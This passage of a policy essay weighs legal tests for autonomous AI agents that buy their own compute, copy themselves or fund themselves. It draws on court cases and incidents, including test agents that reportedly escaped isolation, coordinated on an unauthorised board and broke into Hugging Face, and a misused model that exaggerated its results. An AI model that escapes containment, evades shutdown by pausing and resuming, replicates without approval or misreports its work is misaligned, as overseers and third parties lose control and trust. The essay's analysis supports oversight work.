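Suppose a statute barred AI systems from obtaining money or computing power unless a person approved the transaction. A design studio runs an agent that makes images for its customers, and lets it spend up to $200 a month on credits from a model provider. Whenever the balance falls below $5, the agent buys another $20 of credits. The agent is buying the computing power it runs on, which is one of the four parts of the 2023 definition of ARA, and nobody approves the individual purchases. The studio would break the law up to ten times a month, although these purchases are as harmless as automatic phone top-ups.

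The obvious fix is to let a person approve a series of purchases in advance. That would protect the studio, but it would also protect someone who tells an agent to earn whatever it can and spend it all on more machines. The copying test has the same problem, and the solution here is similar, which is for the law to specify what the approval must contain.

### What the permission would have to contain

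Drawing on the payment schemes, an exemption could require the permission to name a principal, meaning the person or company the agent acts for, and to set a spending cap, a purpose and an expiry date. It could also require that the principal keeps the power to revoke the permission and that the agent's income belongs to the principal.

Two difficult cases help test these conditions. In the first, the agent that earns $36 a day and costs $30 to run has a known owner, who tells it to reinvest all its earnings in copies of itself, without limit. In the second, an owner gives an agent an ordinary permission and then dies, goes bankrupt or loses interest, while the agent keeps earning.

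| Condition | Agent told to reinvest without limit | Agent whose owner has left |
|---|---|---|
| Identified principal | Meets it | Meets it on paper |
| Spending cap | Stops growing if one cap covers all copies | Continues below the cap |
| Stated purpose | Meets it if "making money" is enough | Continues with the same purpose |
| Expiry date | Stops unless the owner renews | Stops, if something enforces the date |
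| Power to revoke | Owner could stop it but doesn't want to | Nobody uses the power |
| Income belongs to principal | Stops growing if the agent can't spend its income | Stops when its allowance runs out |

Naming a principal restrains either agent the least, though it gives the authorities someone to contact and victims someone to sue. Stating a purpose is not much better. "Run the studio's image service" would rule out starting a second business, but a court would have to decide whether each purchase served that purpose, and few payment companies could judge that when processing a payment.

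To limit replication, a spending cap has to cover all copies of an agent together and count everything they spend. After 90 days of reinvesting on the earlier optimistic figures, eight agents would be spending a total of $240 a day. If each copy had its own cap of $40 a day, none would ever reach it, but a shared cap of $100 a day would stop the growth at three agents. If the cap counted only spending in excess of income, a profitable agent could grow forever without using any of its allowance.

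The owner could still set the cap at a billion dollars. A legal maximum on the cap would go out of date as computing gets cheaper, and it would hinder large companies that run agents responsibly. It might be better to make the owner pay the allowance in advance with money the agent did not earn. A high cap would then cost the owner money, so few hobbyists would set one at a billion dollars.

An expiry date works on both agents, but copies have to inherit it. If a copy started on day 29 got a fresh 30 days, a line of copies could outlast any permission. Blycha and colleagues' rule that no copy may have wider permissions than its creator would prevent this. The length of the period also matters, because the reinvesting agent could afford one copy in 30 days, but its line could grow to thousands in a year. A person also has to renew the permission. An agent that can read its owner's email might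 well be able to click on a renewal link, so the law should require something like AP2's trusted surface, which the agent doesn't control.

The income rule is probably the most useful of the six, provided that, unlike the Ohio bill, it covers control of the money and not just ownership. If customers pay the $36 into an account that only the owner can use, and the owner sends $30 back to the agent each day, the owner keeps the surplus and the agent cannot buy a copy until the owner decides to pay for one. An owner could defeat this by having the bank automatically return everything to the agent, so the rule needs the cap as well.

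The design studio would meet all six conditions if it added an expiry date to the permission and renewed it when needed. Its name is on the account, the cap is $200, the purpose is clear and customers already pay the studio.

### When the owner leaves

An agent that has lost its owner causes the most trouble when it doesn't depend on a bank. An agent that pays by card usually stops on its own eventually, because its token expires, the bank freezes a dead customer's account, or a bankrupt company's card stops working.

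An agent with its own x402 wallet could keep running for months after its owner's permission expired. Customers would pay into the wallet, and the agent would pay its suppliers from it. As long as every bill was paid on time, nobody would complain, and the hosting firm would have no reason to ask whether the owner was still alive.

The expiry date therefore has to cut off something the agent needs. The wallet could stop signing payments, or the hosting account could close, unless the owner renewed the permission. The agent would then stop if the owner did nothing, whereas now it keeps running. The owner could still build a wallet without this mechanism, and no scheme of permissions would cover an agent deliberately released that way. But the law could punish the owner for leaving the mechanism out, just as it could punish an owner who keeps no way to take the money back.

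Honest owners would sometimes lose a service by accident. If the designer who renews the studio's permission is in hospital when it expires, the image service goes down. The law could reduce this risk by requiring a warning two weeks before the expiry date and letting the owner name a deputy.

The law would also have to settle who inherits an agent. A dead owner's property passes to heirs through an executor, and in England a dissolved company's property generally passes to the Crown. Either could become the principal of an agent they had never heard of. A fair rule would make them responsible only after they learn about the agent, with a short period to adopt it or shut it down. An owner who walks away deserves less sympathy. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* refers to the basic rule that a principal is liable for an agent's conduct. Under that rule,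 owners would remain liable after losing interest, which gives them a good reason to switch off an agent before leaving it.

### Whose permission counts

All these conditions concern permission from the person the agent works for. The company on the other side of the transaction may refuse to deal with agents at all, and American courts are still deciding what legal effect that refusal has.

The leading case is about Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. Perplexity did not give the assistant the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law.

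On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she thought Amazon was likely to show that the assistant lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, even if the customer had given permission.

A federal appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first such ruling on agents that act for users. The decision depended on how the assistant works. The browser on the user's own computer contacts Amazon, while the assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant acts by itself under the direction of Perplexity's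 servers, so Perplexity was responsible for its visits.

Judge Milan Smith, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), wrote for the court that the Act punishes people who access computers, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. On the evidence so far, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. He added that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping. Because he decided the appeal on the word "access", he didn't have to rule on whether the user's permission or Amazon's refusal counts.

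Smith limited the ruling to the facts of the case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant in other ways. He also wrote that Amazon could still regulate its site through its terms of service. The ruling sent the case back to Chesney's court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

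Amazon then relied more on contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she thought should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for Muse as a business, but a delivery app lists the restaurant publicly, while a shopping agent may only do what its user could do by hand.

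*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported the latest ruling on 1 December. A federal judge in California dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. These claims could matter beyond Amazon, since the appeals court's reasoning depended on the user's own computer contacting Amazon. If Perplexity's servers did so for phone users, the answer might be different. The judge has not decided whether the claims are true.

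A ban on unauthorised acquisition would also have to settle whether an AI needs the seller's permission as well as its principal's. If it did, a shop could turn its customers' purchases into offences by editing its terms of service. That would be a strange power to give a shop, and contract law already lets it close accounts and sue. For ordinary purchases, the principal's permission should be enough.

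The owner's permission shouldn't excuse an agent that buys computing power from a supplier that has refused that particular agent. Suppose a hosting firm closes an agent's account because of complaints and tells the owner, and a week later the same agent returns under another name. The firm has refused this customer, not just agents in general. A statute could therefore ignore general terms against agents but count a specific notice to the owner. It would also need to cover abandoned agents, for which a notice may reach nobody. Smith could treat Perplexity's assistant as a tool because a user was directing it, but a court dealing with an abandoned agent would find only the owner's last instruction, which might be years old.

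## How each test sorts harmless and dangerous cases

No case about an abandoned agent seems to have reached a court yet, but five real cases help show how the tests would work in practice. In three of them, people claimed that an agent was covering its own costs. In the other two, agents broke into other organisations' computers while a sponsor paid their costs.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a bot that Andy Ayrey, a web designer, released on X in 2024. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) describes it as a version of the open-weight model Llama 70b, further trained on Ayrey's conversations with Claude. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October, the price of GOAT, a new meme coin inspired by the bot's posts, rose sharply, and a story spread that an AI agent had launched a cryptocurrency and was getting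 rich.

The gift was real, but Ayrey admitted that neither he nor the bot had created GOAT, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. People sent the bot about 1.93 million of the tokens for free, and these were worth just over $1 million on paper when the price first peaked at $0.52. The blog amistrongeryet argued that such valuations are often close to fiction because they multiply all the coins by the price at which a few were traded. Lazar thought enough people were trading GOAT by late October for the bot to be able to sell its tokens for a good part of their value.

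Only Ayrey could have sold them, however. DL News reports in *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* that Ayrey had set up the bot's Bitcoin wallet, and Lazar says the bot could act only through him. Ayrey told Agnew in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he picks among the model's possible outputs, though he also felt that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf. Andreessen called his gift an unconditional research grant to the bot and its creator, and Burt Helm of The Information also described it as apparent funding for Ayrey's project. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey later sold the project's holdings of another token in a private sale.

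Truth Terminal would meet a self-funding test that only compared resources with costs, since Andreessen's gift alone would cover 30 dollars a day for about four and a half years. It would not meet a test that counted only money the agent can spend without a person's approval, because Ayrey controlled the wallet. The result therefore depends on who holds the wallet's key, which the public knows in this case mainly because Ayrey told people. Lazar reports that Ayrey planned to give the bot legal authority over its wallet. If he had also handed over the key, the bot would have become self-funded under the second test that day, with no change in what it posted.

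### The Conway Automaton

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. His Automaton is free software that gives a model a cryptocurrency wallet and lets it rent servers, buy domain names, pay for its own inference and change its own code. Conway Research's introduction to the code defines an automaton partly by the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

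Evidence that any Automaton has covered its costs is thin. Wen said that thousands were running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). His evidence was that they kept checking GitHub, which hosts the code, for new versions. This shows that the programs are running, but not that they earn anything. He was vague about revenue, saying that an agent with a profitable method would not advertise it. He was also loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. If 2,000 agents shared one of those loads, each would get 50 cents, enough to run for 24 minutes at $30 a day.

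At least some of the agents were sponsored by the man who had announced that they didn't need a sponsor. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post signed by an agent called Fortune Cat, gives a credit balance of about $7.61 after more than 230 hours on Wen's cloud service. Nobody has verified the post, and the balance doesn't show whether the money came from customers or an owner.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told Wen that the idea was wrong. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objected that it lengthens the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, roughly the gap between what an AI system does and a person's judgment of it. He thought that for now the result was low-quality content that solved nobody's problems, and that once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, the greater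 distance would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that was bad for humans.

Wen argues that it is safer to build such agents in public, where people can watch them develop. That is reasonable for the code, but outsiders who read it may still not know what thousands of running agents are doing, and anyone can run a version with the safeguards removed. Buterin's objection doesn't quite support a self-funding test, because a sponsor who pays the bill every month but never looks at the agent's work is as distant from it as a stranger. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that he also criticised these "sovereign" agents for relying on models that belong to centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That reliance also means those companies can refuse the agents' requests.

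Wen expects most Automatons to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-up companies. That would make it hard for a regulator to pick out the self-funded ones. Suppose 5,000 are running and 50 of them, or 1 per cent, fund themselves. Suppose an audit identifies all 50 but wrongly counts 5 per cent of the others as self-funded, because it mistakes an owner's top-up for a sale. It would flag about 250 agents by mistake, so about five of every six agents on the regulator's list would be there in error.

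### A bot that bought a server for another bot

The same month, Roland Bewick, a Bitcoin enthusiast from New Zealand, announced that his OpenClaw bot had "given birth". The bot, Molty21, had used Bitcoin to rent a server, buy credits for an AI model and start a second bot, AuTomek. Bewick said it did this without human intervention. The company that sold the credits called it the first documented case of an agent autonomously buying credits from the company.

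The purchases are plausible, since the AI Security Institute had found a year earlier that agents were good at renting machines. But all the evidence comes from people with something to promote. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw* mentions at the end that its source was a post AuTomek wrote for the company that makes the bots' wallet. The new bot's first job was to publicize that company, starting with the story of its own creation.

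Nothing suggests that Molty21 earned the money. The article calls it "pocket money", and Bewick explained that someone only has to give a bot a wallet and a model.

A copying test would probably apply to Bewick's bot. The Beijing scientists' wording requires human approval and assistance, and Bewick's point was that nobody had assisted. If approval were enough, a court would have to decide whether wanting a bot to be able to start other bots counts as approving this one. The self-funding test would depend on whether the wallet let Bewick take the money back. If it did, he was a sponsor. If it didn't, Molty21 was self-funded until the money ran out, even though it was a marketing experiment that harmed nobody.

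### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most serious of the five cases, the agents did not need their own money. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. MeriTalk reported that the models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and that OpenAI later acknowledged they had also accessed four other publicly available services.

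METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The evidence here is much better than for the hobby bots. The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, OpenAI then admitted that they were, and an outside organisation examined the agents' behaviour. METR's account of what the agents did is more certain than its explanation of why they did it.

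None of the three new tests would have applied. OpenAI had started the agents and was paying for the processors, so there was no unapproved copy, just as there is none when automatic scaling adds a machine. The number of agents does not distinguish this case from a harmless one, because the insurer in the earlier example runs nearly as many. The adaptation test requires the agents to recover from a takedown, and OpenAI moved to contain them only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

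Existing criminal law also handles this case badly. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent, as in the ROME mining case. Unlike in that case, there was an outside victim, who could sue. Even the AI Kill Switch Act might not apply, because it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and OpenAI could argue that it was running a structured test. The government could reply that a test stops being structured when it reaches a company that never agreed to take part.

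### A state-linked espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group had told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic investigated and closed the accounts it found over about ten days.

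This is the company's own account, and it published few technical details that would let outsiders check it. It also admitted that the model sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the share of the work the AI did may be a poor measure of how much it did well.

The operators started the sessions and paid for them. If they came back with new accounts after the ban, people would have opened those too. A copying, self-funding or adaptation test would therefore miss the campaign, while existing laws against unauthorised access clearly cover it. Those laws don't help much when the state that sponsored the suspects protects them, but a new test for AI agents wouldn't make arrests any easier.

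### The results side by side

This table shows what each test does with the cases on the evidence available:

| Case | Who could stop it | Copying test | Self-funding test | Adaptation test | Existing criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | Does not apply | Applies if gifts in a wallet Ayrey controls count | Does not apply | No offence reported |
| Conway Automatons | Wen, their owners and the model companies | Applies if they copy themselves as advertised | Applies to any that cover their costs | No evidence | No offence reported |
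| OpenClaw bots | Bewick, the server firm and the credit seller | Applies unless a general wish counts as approval | Applies if Bewick can't take the money back | No evidence | No offence reported |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | A break-in, but no sign of a guilty person |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic and the operators | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |

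The copying and self-funding tests might apply to hobby projects and would miss both attacks. The adaptation test doesn't clearly apply to any of the cases. That spares the hobbyists, but it doesn't prove the test is accurate, because nobody seems to have tried to take down any of the three bots. Existing law gives a sensible answer in four of the five cases.

The self-funding test would also treat rich and poor owners differently. A government could spend $10,000 a day on an agent for years without meeting the test, because the agent would never need an income. A student's bot that earned $2 a day on a server costing $1.50 would meet it.

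These five cases are a small and biased sample. People heard about the bots because their owners wanted publicity, and about the attacks because victims or developers reported them. The self-funding test is meant to catch agents that quietly do small jobs to pay for their servers, but such an agent would have attracted no attention.

### Is the test only about the off switch?

Supporters of the self-funding test can accept every entry in the table. They would say that the test is meant to find agents that nobody can stop by withholding money, and that a law does not have to deal with every harm AI can do. In each of the five cases somebody could still stop the agents, so on this view other laws should deal with the attacks.

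This is a good answer to the objection that the test misses espionage, which was a crime long before AI agents existed. It is less convincing about Hugging Face. OpenAI had complete control of the machines throughout, but being able to shut them down helps only if someone knows it is time to do so. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. The usual advantage of having a sponsor is that someone eventually questions the bill. If each of the 700 agents had cost $30 a day, three days would have come to $63,000, which is probably too little to stand out in the accounts of a large AI company.

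The espionage case raises a different problem, which is who can stop the agents. Anthropic could close the accounts because the group was using Anthropic's private model. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own processors, nobody outside it could have stopped the agents, and the self-funding test would still not have applied, since a sponsor was paying. For the victims, an agent whose sponsor refuses to stop it is no better than one without a sponsor. Supporters of the test could reply that courts can charge a sponsor and governments can sanction one. That is true, but then what matters is whether someone is accountable for the agent, and who pays is only a clue to that.

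Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take the opposite approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced on 3 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would prohibit AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, whoever pays for them, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders' office cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill. The bill might well have prevented the attack, because it would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. But it would also stop a great deal of harmless work, which is the same error as flagging hobby bots on a much larger scale.

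### Combining the tests

One way to reduce the errors is to require an agent to meet both the self-funding and the adaptation test. Another is to apply the law when an agent meets either of them and has no accountable owner, meaning an identified person or company that a court can reach and that keeps a working way to stop the agent. Because none of the real cases clearly meets even one of the two tests, the table includes two invented agents:

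| Case | Meets both tests | Meets either test and has no accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | No | No, while Ayrey answers for it |
| Conway Automatons | No evidence that any do | Only those that cover their costs and have no known owner |
| OpenClaw bots | No | No, if Bewick answers for both bots |
| Hugging Face attack | No | No, because OpenAI answers for the agents |
| Espionage campaign | No | No, because the operators paid and kept the agents going |
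| Invented: an agent with no owner that pays one hosting firm and stops if the firm closes its account | No | Yes |
| Invented: the same agent, but it reopens elsewhere | Yes | Yes |

Requiring both tests would protect almost every hobbyist, but it gives up the self-funding test's main attraction, that the law can act while one hosting firm could still stop the agent. It also takes longer. If a court needs 90 days of accounts and then 90 days of evidence that the agent recovers, the agent in the earlier optimistic example would have become 64 agents by the end. Two conditions are also harder to prove than one. If a prosecutor could prove each condition in 60 per cent of the cases where it was true, they could prove both in only about 36 per cent of the cases where both were true, assuming the difficulties were unrelated. Requiring both tests suits a serious criminal offence, where convicting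 the wrong person is worse than missing a case, better than it suits a system for finding agents early.

The version with an accountable owner lets the authorities act sooner and rely less on the accounts. The audit described earlier correctly found 50 self-funded Automatons and wrongly flagged about 250 others. The authorities could send a notice to everyone who seemed to be running one of the 300. If 280 owners showed that they could stop their agents, the authorities would have only 20 agents left to investigate, and it would no longer matter which of the 280 had been flagged by mistake. An owner could reply simply by sending a signed mandate with a spending cap and an expiry date.

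The test would still sometimes lead to the shutdown of harmless agents, such as one that runs a useful newsletter after its owner has died. That mistake does fairly little harm if the consequence is an order to the hosting firm rather than prison for anyone, and an heir or a customer could take over the newsletter and ask for it to be restored.

The Hugging Face attack is still the most serious case that the legal tests miss. OpenAI was a fully accountable owner, but its agents broke into another company and it did not notice for a week. Adding more conditions about money or recovery would not fix this. To prevent a repeat, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during testing and report what went wrong, however the agents were funded.

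The other remaining error comes from owners who exist only on paper. Someone who would rent out a verified account for $150 might also sign a form as an agent's owner. A regulator could ask such an owner to stop the agent for an hour, but an agent trying to keep running could pause on request and resume afterwards. The owner would instead have to show that they could cut off the agent's server or wallet without its cooperation.
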